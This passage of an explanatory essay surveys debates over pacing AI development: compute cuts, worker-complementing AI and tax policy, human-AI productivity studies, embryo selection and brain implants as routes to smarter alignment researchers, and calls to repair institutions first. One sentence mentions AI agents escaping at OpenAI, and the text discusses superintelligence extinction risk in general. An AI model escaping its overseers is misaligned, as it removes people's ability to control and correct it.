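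The length of the cut is plausible. MIRI cites a historical rate at which training efficiency triples each year. At that rate, better methods would nearly cancel a 90% cut in two years and would fully cancel a 99% cut in a little over four. Researchers would probably improve their methods more slowly with so few chips to test them on, so the cut might remain effective for longer.

The plan has major drawbacks, however. Buterin's cut would switch off most AI that people already rely on, whereas MIRI's treaty would let them keep using existing models. A hospital could not get an exemption without every other user getting one too. Any one of the three bodies could stop the world's AI industry by refusing to sign, which gives it a lot of leverage in unrelated disputes. Chips already in use also lack the necessary component. Because the hardware would survive, the cut would leave a compute overhang.

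Buterin would prepare the switch now but hope not to use it. He meant the cut to buy time for defensive work, and thought a year of urgent effort could be worth many years of complacency. He is closer to Amodei than to Andreessen on pausing, since he and Amodei would both slow AI for a limited time if people used the time well.

### The Turing Trap

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, is more concerned with what AI does than with how fast it improves. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), he argued that researchers and managers had spent too long trying to make machines imitate people. The title refers to Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if it is mistaken for a human. Brynjolfsson asks readers to imagine an inventor in ancient Greece who automated every job of the time. People would have had plenty of pottery and tunics without working, but no vaccines or aeroplanes. Most later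 gains in living standards came from doing things that nobody could do before.

AI that imitates workers also weakens their bargaining power. Suppose a worker with an ordinary tool produces 100 units a day and the company produces nothing without her. She can demand a good share of the 100. If the company buys a machine that produces 120 alone and 130 with her help, total output rises, but her help adds only 10 units, so the company will pay her at most the value of those 10. The owners get the rest. Workers who lose their economic value may also lose political influence, and then they cannot vote themselves a share of the new wealth.

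Brynjolfsson blames government policy as well as engineers and managers. The economist Michael Spence also blames government policy. In Stanford HAI's *A Human-Centered Approach to the AI Revolution* (2022), he says that the tax system favours companies that install machines over those that hire people. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimated that the United States taxed labour at roughly 25–33% and equipment and software at about 5%. A company could therefore save money by replacing a worker with a slightly less productive machine.

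In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson proposed taxing employment and equipment at the same rate, restricting the surveillance of workers, and funding research into tools that complement human skills. They also proposed a group of AI experts in government who could advise public schools and hospitals on which tools help their staff.

These remedies would correct a real bias, but a tax officer cannot easily tell assistance from automation. If a tool helps each call-centre worker handle 15% more calls, and the number of calls stays the same, the company needs 13% fewer workers. Whether the tool eliminates jobs depends on how much more work customers want done, which officials cannot determine by examining the software. Equal tax rates avoid this problem because officials do not have to classify anything.

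If Brynjolfsson's diagnosis is right, a pause alone would only delay the replacement of workers, because companies would still have the same reasons to replace them when it ended.

### Kumar and Rao on pacing

Ravi Kumar S runs Cognizant, a large company that installs and manages software for other businesses. He opposed pacing in *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (Kumar, 2026), which TIME published on 28 September, 16 days after Amodei called for pacing. He wants AI to amplify human labour rather than eliminate it, according to TIME's *Why Cognizant CEO Ravi Kumar S Wants to Tax AI Use* (2026). He told Fortune (2026) that Cognizant had hired 20,000 entry-level graduates in the previous year and expected to hire more in 2026. A history graduate who could direct AI agents might qualify for one of its new jobs. Cognizant has also laid people off, so the hiring figure alone doesn't show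 whether AI has increased employment there.

Kumar has a large financial interest in the use of AI. In October he told investors that four growth areas, including automating clients' core operations with agents, were together a multibillion-dollar opportunity, according to Gandharv's *Cognizant Q3 Earnings* (2026). In November Cognizant assigned more than 25,000 staff to installing Anthropic's Claude for clients, according to Rediff's *Cognizant Launches New AI Capability Group With 25,000 Professionals* (2026).

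It is less obvious that pacing would hurt Cognizant, which earns money by helping companies use models. Most companies have barely begun to use the ones that exist, and a cap on computing for research could leave more chips for Cognizant's clients. Supporters of pacing have interests too. Ben Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that their concern may be sincere but argues that the leading labs would also benefit strategically from time to deal with the gaps that fast model improvement has opened.

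People who want AI to assist workers could either support or oppose slowing it down. The blog Noahpinion breaks the AI employees' July letter into three claims: that companies are close to automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that an option to slow it is a good response. Good results from AI in offices and call centres are not evidence for or against any of these claims. An opponent of pacing must deny at least one of them, or show that pacing would harm workers and customers enough to outweigh the danger.

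Venkatesh Rao argues that people who want speed should support pacing. His summary, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapts a common military saying. The idea is that someone who rushes a difficult manoeuvre makes mistakes, and correcting them takes more time than rushing saved.

Cruise, which fell behind the more careful Waymo in self-driving cars, is an example. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and California suspended its permits. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis the following year. For AI in general, suppose that racing would reach some useful goal in four years but carries a 50% chance of an accident after which governments ban the work for three years. The average time is then five and a half years. If a slower approach takes five years and cuts the chance of such an accident to 10%, it averages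 5.3 years. (These numbers are invented, and a slightly smaller accident risk would make racing faster.)

So Rao's conclusion holds only if haste makes a serious accident much more likely and governments would respond harshly. Governments responded mildly to the agents' escape at OpenAI this summer. Rao's argument also doesn't justify the decades of delay that MIRI wants. It may still appeal to many optimists because, as Mowshowitz points out in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, what the letter's opponents imagine as fast progress is very fast by historical standards but "not all that fast" compared with what its supporters expect. Some optimists might find that a paced frontier moved as quickly as they had hoped.

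### How much AI assistance raises output

The case for AI assistance depends on people and AI working well together. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023, final version 2025), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-support workers at a large software company as the company gradually gave them a tool that suggested replies during chats. METR tested experienced programmers on their own open-source projects in July 2025, and in February 2026 it published new results with a warning about them. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combines earlier experiments.

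| Study | Design | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2023–25 | Compared workers before and after they got the tool with those still waiting | 5,172 support workers | 15% more problems solved per hour |
| METR, July 2025 | Allowed or forbade AI at random for each task | 16 programmers, 246 tasks | Tasks took 19% longer with AI |
| METR, February 2026 | Same method, newer tools | 57 programmers, over 800 tasks | Tasks took 18% less time for those who had taken part before and 4% less for new recruits |
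| Vaccaro and colleagues, October 2024 | Meta-analysis of experiments from 2020–23 | 106 experiments, 370 results | Pairs did worse than the better of person and AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations |

In the call centre, the tool's effects varied widely between workers. New and less skilled workers became faster and better, and those with two months' experience who used the tool did about as well as those with six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled gained a little speed and lost a little quality. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the tool learned the best workers' practices and spread them to others. That is encouraging for anyone who wants AI to reduce inequality at work, though the best workers received no reward for the work the tool learned from.

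This is good evidence because the sample is large and the setting was real work. But the tool, introduced in 2020 and 2021, used an early model that could not have handled most of the calls alone. A company choosing software in 2026 can also consider letting it handle conversations without a worker.

The programmers in METR's first study expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20%. It had not saved them time. They knew their projects extremely well, so there was less for AI to add, and they spent time checking and correcting its code. Sixteen people are a small sample, but the gap between their estimates and the measured result is a good reason to distrust surveys in which workers say AI makes them more productive.

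The newer results instead show programmers working faster with AI, though the time saved was not clearly different from zero in either group. METR thinks these results understate the benefit because many programmers would no longer do certain tasks without AI and left them out of the experiment. Those were probably the tasks where AI helped most. METR judged that programmers in early 2026 were probably faster with AI than they had been a year earlier, but could not say by how much. Its first result is therefore out of date as a guide to current tools.

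Narayanan observed that speeding up a software team's programmers does not always speed up the company. According to Gandharv, AI was helping with more than half of Cognizant's software development by the end of September, but that figure measures use, not output.

A study of thousands of conversations between people and chatbots, which Stanford HAI described in October 2026, also suggests that productive outcomes depend on how the collaboration unfolds. The study was observational, so more capable people may simply have had better conversations.

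### When AI does the task better alone

Vaccaro and colleagues asked a harder question than the other two groups, which was whether a person and an AI together do better than the better of the two alone. On average in their data, the pairs did worse. A randomly chosen result from a pair would beat one from the better partner roughly 44% of the time. People with AI still did much better than people without it, by 0.64 standard deviations.

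When people were better than the AI, human-AI pairs beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Pairs lost performance when choosing between given answers and showed signs of a gain when producing something new, such as text or images. The gain is much less certain because only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks. The experiments also predate most of today's models.

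In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases and let a random half use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who didn't use it, so the doctors gained little from a tool that outperformed them. But they had little training in using it, and the researchers had already picked out the relevant facts, which is much of the work in a real clinic.

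A simple calculation shows why a person finds it harder to help as the AI improves. Suppose an AI handles 1,000 cases and gets 900 right. If a doctor corrects half of its 100 mistakes, the pair does better than the AI alone so long as she wrongly overrules fewer than 50 of its 900 correct answers, or about 5.6%. If the AI gets 980 right and she still corrects half its mistakes, she can wrongly overrule fewer than 10 of 980, or about 1%. She has to be far more careful just to be useful, and with so few mistakes to find she is likely to pay less attention. (Whether people also lose the ability to spot them is a separate matter for experiments on skill.)

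AI that assists people can later make their help largely unnecessary, as happened in chess. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had computers, because the amateurs were better at deciding when to trust each program. Within about fifteen years, the best programs were so strong that a human partner usually added little or nothing.

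Unlike chess, most jobs consist of many tasks, and a person can keep those that AI does badly, such as finding out what a customer wants. People may also insist on a human judge or nurse even if a machine makes fewer mistakes. And if computing is scarce, companies will use AI where its advantage is greatest and leave other work to people, even if AI would be better at that too. But scarcity protects jobs better than wages, since no company will pay a person much more than it would cost to have AI do the same work, and that limit falls as computing gets cheaper.

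AI is likely to assist workers for a long time in some jobs and only briefly in others, and the faster it improves, the sooner that assistance will end. People who want AI to assist workers therefore have a reason to support slowing its development. Slower progress would lengthen the period in which a person and an AI do better together than the AI does alone, and it would give workers more time to move to tasks where they still contribute.

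Pacing AI development would make workers wait longer for better tools. The delay would also do little for them if companies used it to automate more jobs with existing models, which no current pacing proposal would prevent. Anyone who supports pacing for workers' sake should therefore also support taxing labour and machines equally, which Congress could do without slowing AI.

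## Enhancing human beings before building superintelligence

AI assistance stops helping a worker once the AI does better alone. Some people would respond by enhancing human abilities, though they disagree about whether AI development has to pause in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares want a long halt, during which biotechnology would produce people smart enough to solve alignment. Musk's plan needs no halt, because he hopes Neuralink's implants will let people keep up with AI as it advances.

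### Cleverer people as a way out of a halt

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that alignment is solvable, but that today's researchers can't reliably tell a real solution from one that only sounds right. They compare this to the trouble alchemists had with making gold, except that a failed attempt to align superintelligence could kill everyone.

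Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want researchers who can get a hard theory right from little evidence, as Einstein did with general relativity. They think people slightly beyond Einstein's level might catch themselves rationalising and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they won't. They would trust such people more than an AI doing the same job, because their brains and emotions would be much like everyone else's.

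The halt MIRI proposes would rule out testing a theory of alignment on a real superintelligence, but enhanced researchers might produce a theory good enough to rely on without that test. However, everyone else would struggle to check it and would have to trust the researchers' confidence. This is a milder version of the problem with asking an AI to solve alignment.

Yudkowsky and Soares are unsure that enhancement would work and want other options explored too. They would work with people who think enhancement should be illegal, provided those people support a halt. Lee Konstantinou, a literary scholar, writes in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans* that their book plays down their transhumanism to build such a coalition. Transhumanism is the belief that people should use technology to go beyond human limits. Konstantinou rejects that belief but still takes their warning seriously.

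### Choosing among embryos

Intelligence depends partly on thousands of genetic variants, most with tiny effects. Researchers compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their test results and estimate how strongly each variant is associated with a higher result. A polygenic score adds up these estimates for one person or embryo. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can have several embryos tested and implant the one with the highest score.

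Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, give an approximate formula for the average gain over a randomly chosen embryo:

gain ≈ 0.77 × σ × *r* × √(ln *n*)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the trait (15 points for IQ), *r* is the correlation between the score and the trait, and *n* is the number of embryos. Doubling the correlation doubles the gain. Adding embryos helps much less, because siblings' scores cluster around the family average and each extra embryo is less likely to beat the best so far.

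The table replaces the approximation with the exact average for the best of *n* random draws. A score that explained 4.3% of the variation in IQ was about the best available to Karavani and colleagues in 2019. The blog post *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* uses a large study of siblings to put the ceiling for scores based on common variants at 14%.

| Embryos | Gain if the score explains 4.3% | Gain if it explains 14% |
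|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 IQ points | 2.2 IQ points |
| 5 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 12.9 |

In simulations by Karavani and colleagues, based on real people's genomes, choosing the embryo with the highest genetic score gained about 2.5 IQ points with five embryos (typical for one IVF cycle) and 3 with ten. The researchers also say that 1,000 embryos would gain only 1.7 times as much as ten. That figure comes from a rough formula. The exact ratio is about 2.1, which is still small for a hundred times as many embryos.

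The 14% ceiling may be somewhat too low, because short intelligence tests are noisy, which makes the genetic effect look smaller than it is. Even so, six points is less than the typical eight-point difference between one person's results on two tests taken a month apart.

Companies advertise bigger numbers. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reported that Nucleus's model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the highest and the lowest, choosing the highest would beat a random choice by only about half that, or seven points.

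The result for any one child is very uncertain. In one of Karavani and colleagues' examples, parents of average IQ choose from ten embryos using a score that explains 15% of the variation in IQ. Their child's expected IQ is 106, but the 95% range is about 88 to 125, with roughly a one-in-four chance of falling below the population average. When Karavani and colleagues looked at height in large families, the child with the top score was the tallest in only a quarter of them, according to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*.

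Carmi Lab also warns that scores work less well between siblings than between strangers, and considerably worse in people of non-European descent. Parents might also unknowingly select for health risks, since genetic tendencies towards higher IQ correlate with risks of anorexia and autism.

ASRM (2025), the professional society for American fertility specialists, concluded that polygenic screening is not ready for clinical use. In *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)*, its ethics committee rules out nonmedical trait selection altogether. American parents can still buy such screening. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026) reports that Nucleus offers predictions of intelligence alongside screening for about 2,000 hereditary diseases. Live Science (2026) notes that there is no agreed standard for how accurate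 a prediction must be before anyone uses it to choose an embryo.

These gains are far too small for solving alignment. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets a target of many people seven standard deviations (105 IQ points) above average, while choosing the best of ten embryos gains less than half of one standard deviation. Even so, a small average gain has a large effect at the top of the range. If a million children with average parents gained six points on average, the number above 145 would roughly triple, from about 1,350 to 4,000. But if IQ had the same average and spread worldwide, about 11 million people alive today would be above 145. Training a few thousand more of them in alignment research would be quicker than waiting for the children to grow up.

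### Repeated selection and gene editing

A much larger gain would need methods that don't yet work in people. One is in vitro gametogenesis, the growing of eggs and sperm from ordinary cells, which has not yet produced a human child. With it, scientists could take cells from the best embryo, turn them into new eggs or sperm, and select again, getting through several generations in the laboratory before any child was born.

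Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA directly. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A third edited child followed, and a court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison. The twins' cells did not all carry the same changes, and the changes differed from the natural mutation he was trying to copy.

Gene editing to treat patients has gone much better. Regulators in Britain and the United States approved a treatment for sickle-cell disease in 2023, and in 2025 American doctors treated a baby's rare metabolic disorder with an edit designed for him alone. These treatments change some of the patient's cells and are not meant to affect any children the patient has later.

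Nobody has reported editing an embryo to raise intelligence. This would be much harder than correcting one faulty gene because it would take many edits, each of which could go wrong. Researchers would also have to know which variants cause differences in intelligence, whereas a polygenic score can work reasonably well with variants that tend to be inherited alongside the causal ones.

### What brain implants can do

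Brain–computer interfaces pick up signals from the brain through electrodes, and software turns them into commands. Neuralink reported that 12 people with severe paralysis had its implant by September 2025, and that its trials had 21 participants by January 2026. Its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, can move a cursor and play games by thinking. In 2024 he reached about 8 bits per second on the company's cursor test, while its engineers reached about 10 using a mouse. In a separate American study published that year, a man who had largely lost his speech to motor neurone disease communicated with about 97% of words correct at about 32 words a minute, compared with around 150 in ordinary conversation.

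These devices have restored abilities that some people had lost to illness or injury. None has made a healthy person think better, and Arbaugh's rate is still slightly below what a person can reach with a mouse.

In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that we can't. They compare the attempt to using 1908 technology to build a cyborg horse that could race a Model T. A screen already delivers words about as fast as people can take them in, so an implant would have to put knowledge into the brain in a form that fits what a person already knows. Nobody is close to understanding how the brain stores knowledge. If researchers learned how, AI companies might use the discovery before doctors could.

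Musk's plan might still help if people only had to direct AI systems, not match them. But a faster connection would improve supervision only if typing and reading were slowing it down. Someone reviewing an AI's research plan spends most of the time trying to understand it, and a faster way to approve plans could lead people to approve ones they don't yet understand.

### Why the children would need a halt of decades

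If parents choose an embryo in 2027, the child would be born in 2028 and could start research at about 22, in 2050. A commenter on the forum post *New cause area human intelligence amplification* also allows at least 20–25 years from birth. If methods strong enough to matter take another ten years to develop, the first such researchers would start in 2060, and Yudkowsky and Soares would give them years or decades to work on the problem. Under Plan A, superintelligence arrives in 2040, when a child born in 2028 would be 12.

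Another forum post, *FAQ isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help*, concedes that genetic methods would be almost useless if AGI came within 15 years. The table uses a simple model like the post's, in which AGI has the same chance of arriving each year.

| Chance of AGI each year | Chance that none arrives in 23 years |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 5% | 31% |
| 1% | 79% |

The post argues that starting early is still worthwhile. If enhanced people would make the world safe in 40 years instead of 50, and AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the ten years saved reduce the risk of extinction by about five percentage points. With a 10% chance each year, the reduction is about one point. These figures assume that AGI arriving first would mean extinction and that enhanced people would remove the danger, so they are best treated as upper limits.

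The post also doubts that AGI is near, partly because current AI systems are much worse than people at forming good new concepts. That view is harder to defend after a year in which AI produced proofs of famous conjectures. Its more persuasive argument is that a pause needs a purpose: "But what is a pause for?" If governments stopped AI development for 20 years and nobody began work on a longer-term solution, they would face the same problem at the end, perhaps with a weaker treaty.

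A halt of that length has a large downside on Bostrom's reckoning, because about 1.4 billion people would die in 23 years at today's rate, equal to a little over a sixth of the current population. By the simplified version of his rule, a 20% risk from superintelligence would have to fall to roughly 3% to make up for those deaths. A 50% risk would have to fall to about 39%, and a 95% risk only to about 94%. So the plan makes sense to Yudkowsky and Soares, who think catastrophe is nearly certain, but very little sense to someone who puts the risk at 20% and counts only people alive now.

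Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but the FAQ post gives several reasons to doubt that it would be faster. Researchers can learn which genetic variants matter by studying people who already exist, whereas each trial of a new brain treatment would take months or years. Adult brains are also less flexible than children's, and the skull and the blood-brain barrier make them difficult to treat. Animal tests can show whether a treatment is safe, but not whether it makes people smarter. The post would still lean toward switching to adult methods if a government funded them on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

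### Why evolution has not already done it

People often suspect that tampering with a healthy brain will do more harm than good. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) turn this suspicion into a test. If a change would be beneficial, they ask, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They accept three kinds of answer.

The first is that conditions have changed. The brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, which was a serious disadvantage when food was scarce but matters little where food is plentiful. The birth canal also limited the size of a baby's head until caesareans became safe. A treatment that made brains grow slightly more before birth might therefore have been harmful 100,000 years ago but useful now.

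Evolution could not have produced some enhancements, however useful they would have been. For example, no series of small mutations could have put a radio transmitter in the skull. Natural selection also favours leaving descendants, whether or not they are happy or good at mathematics, so people sometimes want traits that it did not favour.

Drugs that reduce the need for sleep do worse on the test. Sleep saves energy, which matters less now, but it also has other functions that scientists don't fully understand. Bostrom and colleagues advise caution in such cases because nobody knows what people would lose by sleeping less.

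Ordinary embryo selection looks fairly safe. Harmful mutations keep appearing, and natural selection removes the mildly harmful ones slowly, which would explain why not everyone already has the better variants. Parents who choose one embryo from ten could also have had that child by chance. But on a normal curve, only about one person in a trillion would be seven standard deviations above average in intelligence. Only about 100 billion people have ever lived, so there is no evidence on whether such a brain would be healthy.

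### Who would be enhanced, and who would decide

Rich families would probably get these methods first. D'Agostino (2026) warns in *Optimized Offspring* that some are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. Public funding could reduce this inequality, as it does for other medicine. But for the scores to work equally well for everyone, researchers would also need much more data from people of non-European descent.

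Equal access also conflicts with the aim of making alignment research safe. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that a team of genetically engineered geniuses might seize power, so they would start with visibly altruistic people, raise their intelligence slowly and put them in a well-designed institution. That might work for adults, but nobody can confidently pick an embryo for altruism. If everyone had access to enhancement, nobody would control what the enhanced people do. *HIA and X-risk part 2*, by a blogger writing as tsvibt, who works on enhancement, assumes that everyone would have access, because limiting it would be impractical and unfair.

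Konstantinou reports Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres's criticism that such ideas revive eugenics, the movement that led governments to sterilise people they considered inferior. Defenders can answer that parents would be choosing freely and that no government would stop anyone having children. But if officials came to believe that humanity's survival depended on cleverer children, they would have a strong motive to press parents into having them. Fechtel (2026) argues in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* that screening companies already pressure parents to help their children compete from the start of life.

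Children born through embryo selection or editing cannot consent to it, though nobody consents to their own genes. Selection does not harm the child who is born, because that child would otherwise not have existed. Editing is harder to defend because it alters a particular embryo, and that person and perhaps their descendants live with any mistakes. In both cases, adults would be having children partly to solve a problem that adults created. The children might reasonably prefer not to be researchers in 2050, so a plan that respected their freedom would need far more children than researchers.

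### Whether cleverer people would be wiser, or just faster

Intelligence tests don't measure good judgement. Newton was one of the greatest scientists ever, yet he spent years on alchemy. His example casts some doubt on Yudkowsky and Soares's hope that greater intelligence would prevent this kind of mistake.

tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, replies that wisdom is itself a difficult mental task and that more brainpower should help with it. Intelligence may help people foresee consequences, but it also helps them argue for what they already want to believe. The FAQ post suggests enhancing many people, so that some happen to be wise as well. That is more realistic than expecting wisdom to follow automatically, though someone would still have to recognise the wise ones.

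A more serious objection is that cleverer people might build superintelligence sooner. In the second of the two posts, tsvibt makes this case against his own work. New AI methods depend on hard ideas, which clever people are good at having. Passing and enforcing laws depends more on explaining the danger, negotiating and resisting lobbyists. Extra intelligence would speed up that work less, so researchers could get ahead of regulators.

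The danger would be greatest during a halt, because MIRI's proposed ban on research would already be hard to enforce, and a generation of geniuses would make enforcement much harder.

tsvibt's main reply is a reversal test. Few people think that making everyone less intelligent would reduce the risk of extinction, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly right, so raising it probably helps. But the first step is doubtful in the case of AI. A world with fewer brilliant engineers would very likely have taken longer to build these systems, although it would also have been worse at making them safe.

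tsvibt also expects cleverer AI researchers to see the danger and stop. The lab leaders who signed the 2023 statement about extinction did not stop, but under a halt that worked, the pressure to race would be much weaker and tsvibt's hope more reasonable.

Finally, tsvibt questions the sincerity of critics who say that extra intelligence would make things worse. He argues that if society reliably turns ability into harm, they should be trying to repair society. People can sincerely notice a problem without working on it, but he is right that the objection gives these critics a reason to repair society, which means finding out what makes people use their abilities badly and fixing that before enhancing anyone.

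## The view that human conditions should be restored first

Some people would accept tsvibt's challenge to repair society, and think that repair should come before any increase in human power. They argue roughly as follows.

1. People need judgement, attention and working institutions to use a powerful technology well.
2. In many places, these are in poor condition.
3. Augmentation multiplies the effects of whatever people already do, including their mistakes.
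4. So people should repair these conditions before they augment anyone.

A pope, two law professors, a newspaper columnist and a magazine editor have each defended parts of this view. Each would reject much of what the others want, and they disagree about whether to pause AI.

### When extra power makes things worse

Suppose a government agency makes 100 decisions a year. Each good decision adds 1 point and each bad one subtracts 4. If 70 of them are good, the agency does 50 points of net harm (70 − 30 × 4). A tool that doubles the effect of every decision raises the harm to 100. But if the agency first trains its staff so that 85 decisions are good, it gains 25 points, and the tool then doubles that to 50.

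The table compares the two orders over two years for this agency and for a better one. The numbers are invented.

| Good decisions before and after repair | Tool in year 1, repair in year 2 | Repair in year 1, tool in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 70, then 85 | −100 + 50 = −50 | 25 + 50 = 75 |
| 90, then 95 | 100 + 150 = 250 | 75 + 150 = 225 |

The weak agency should repair itself before adopting the tool, but the better one should adopt it immediately, because it already does more good than harm and doubling that net benefit would gain more than the training would. Supporters of repair therefore have to show both that augmentation multiplies what is already there and that present conditions are bad enough for repair to come first.

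An agency needs a larger share of good decisions when its mistakes do more harm. In this example, it does net harm if fewer than 80 decisions in 100 are good. If each bad decision lost 99 points, it would need 99 good ones in 100 to break even. The argument is therefore much more persuasive for engineered viruses or self-improving AI than for office software.

The example also assumes that the tool leaves the quality of decisions unchanged. The case for repairing first is stronger if the tool makes staff careless, but if it helps them decide better, the tool is part of the repair.

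### Institutions that were already weak

Hartzog and Silbey (2025), law professors at Boston University, argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that AI makes institutions worse at their work. They use "institutions" to mean the shared norms of a field such as medicine, law or education, which organisations like hospitals and courts put into practice.

People who hold this view describe three kinds of damage. Staff who hand skilled work to AI stop building the expertise they would need to check it. Automated decisions remove the moments when someone might object. For example, a benefits officer who has to refuse a claim in person may notice that the rule is unfair. People who deal with machines instead of each other also get less practice at cooperating with those they disagree with.

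Hartzog and Silbey admit that institutions were "fragile and ineffective" before AI and that removing AI would not necessarily fix them. They would start with inequality, electoral reform, schools and local government. They would also ban some practices, including facial recognition surveillance and the bulk sale of personal data.

They object to the use of AI, not the speed at which developers improve it. A pause in training would leave today's systems in schools and courts, so on their account most of the damage would continue. They also think AI assistance harms institutions even when people use it as well as possible. Their examples don't support a claim that strong. A doctor who lets software type up her notes may have more time to talk to patients and colleagues. Their argument is more convincing for work where people learn by doing the task or where somebody has to answer for the result.

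Pope Leo XIV shares their concern with institutions but draws on Catholic social teaching. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about "safeguarding the human person" in the time of AI. He signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII accepted private industry but insisted that employers owed workers a living wage and that workers could form associations. The date suggests that Leo XIV sees AI, like industry then, as a new source of power that people have to bring under moral and legal rules.

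According to Catholic World News's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026), the Pope told AI scientists in October that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known, but the institutions to put them into practice, especially international ones, are missing. He also wanted people to oversee decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. These conditions apply to how people use AI, however fast it develops. But new international institutions take years to build, so someone who agrees with him has a reason to want more time.

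Catholic teaching contains an older version of the idea that people's character has fallen behind their tools. In the encyclical *Laudato si'* (2015), Pope Francis quoted the theologian Romano Guardini: "contemporary man has not been trained to use power well". The Vatican's 2008 instruction *Dignitas Personae* accepts gene therapy on a patient's body cells in principle but rejects genetic engineering meant to improve healthy people. The Church also opposes IVF, which embryo selection requires.

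### Attention and the habit of deciding

A 2026 column in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, defends AI models and blames social media for training people to avoid mental effort through short videos and endless feeds. It argues that people who can still concentrate use chatbots to test arguments or fill gaps in their knowledge, while people who can't concentrate use them to avoid thinking and spend the time saved on more scrolling.

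The column compares AI to a moving walkway in an airport. If the belt moves at 3 km/h, a person who walks on it at 5 km/h covers 8 km in an hour. A person who stands still on it covers only 3 km, less than the 5 km they would cover by walking on the floor. The author would keep the belt and get people walking again, and therefore wants governments to regulate short-form social media much as they regulate addictive drugs, but not to restrict chatbots.

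This is the clearest version of the claim that whether augmentation helps depends on repair. One weakness is that the author assumes chatbots don't themselves damage concentration or skill, which experiments would need to test. Another is that it is hard to fight distraction without also addressing AI, since machine-learning systems choose the videos in the feed. The column also covers only ordinary use, and attentive people could still lose control of a superintelligence.

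Wolf Tivy thinks people have lost something more basic, the habit of acting on their own judgement. In *Make Yourself Human Again*, a 2023 essay in Palladium, which he then edited, he accepts that AI with general human abilities would be deadly. But he rejects both the campaigners who want to prevent it and the accelerationists who want to hurry it along. He thinks both groups teach their followers that the only things that matter are things they can't affect. He has met young people who gave up having families to work on alignment, and heard an AI executive who was pessimistic about human organisation and hoped AI would solve social problems instead.

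Tivy then asked himself what operating system he would design for a killer superintelligence. He imagined a fast, demanding tool with few protections, and realised he would rather use it than anything made for ordinary users. He concluded that people fear in AI a freedom they have denied themselves. His advice is to "become the unsafe superintelligence that you fear to see in the world".

Tivy wants people to become more powerful, and he sets no upper limit. He does not want to return them to a safe norm, although his title suggests restoration. However, he proposes no implants or gene editing, and he told a transhumanist audience that he was not a transhumanist. In that talk, also called *Make Yourself Human Again* (Tivy, 2024), he described a slowdown as "temporary relief", after which civilisation would return to the same danger.

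He is probably right that people who never make serious decisions become bad at making them. But he would increase their power without any check on how well they use it, which is the danger described in the argument from multiplication. He admits that his advice is unsafe. He also dismisses a slowdown too quickly. Temporary relief is worth having if people use it to repair something.

### Competition as the root cause

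Daniel Schmachtenberger, a writer on global risks, would fix a much larger problem, which he calls the "metacrisis". The overview *Metacrisis* describes it as the idea that AI risk, nuclear war and ecological destruction share a few structural causes, mainly bad economic incentives and competition that works like a prisoner's dilemma.

In *Artificial Intelligence and The Superorganism*, a 2023 episode of the podcast The Great Simplification, Schmachtenberger distinguished intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a goal, from wisdom, the ability to notice what the goal leaves out. A government that maximises national income, for example, may count spending on war and addiction as a success. He thinks markets and rival states already pursue narrow goals too effectively and that AI speeds this up. He said nobody can safely build increasingly general AI under such competition. He wants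 an agreement to slow down, followed by a restructuring of institutions and economies.

He expects the present system to end either in uncontrolled catastrophe or in a dictatorship that prevents catastrophe by force. *Metacrisis as a Framework for AI Governance* describes his search for a "third attractor", a state in which people coordinate without giving anyone total control. Wilberg (2025), in *Metacrisis and AI governance*, notes that AI policy researchers already accept much of the diagnosis, including the dangers of racing. They are less inclined to agree that civilisation as a whole has been working against human values.

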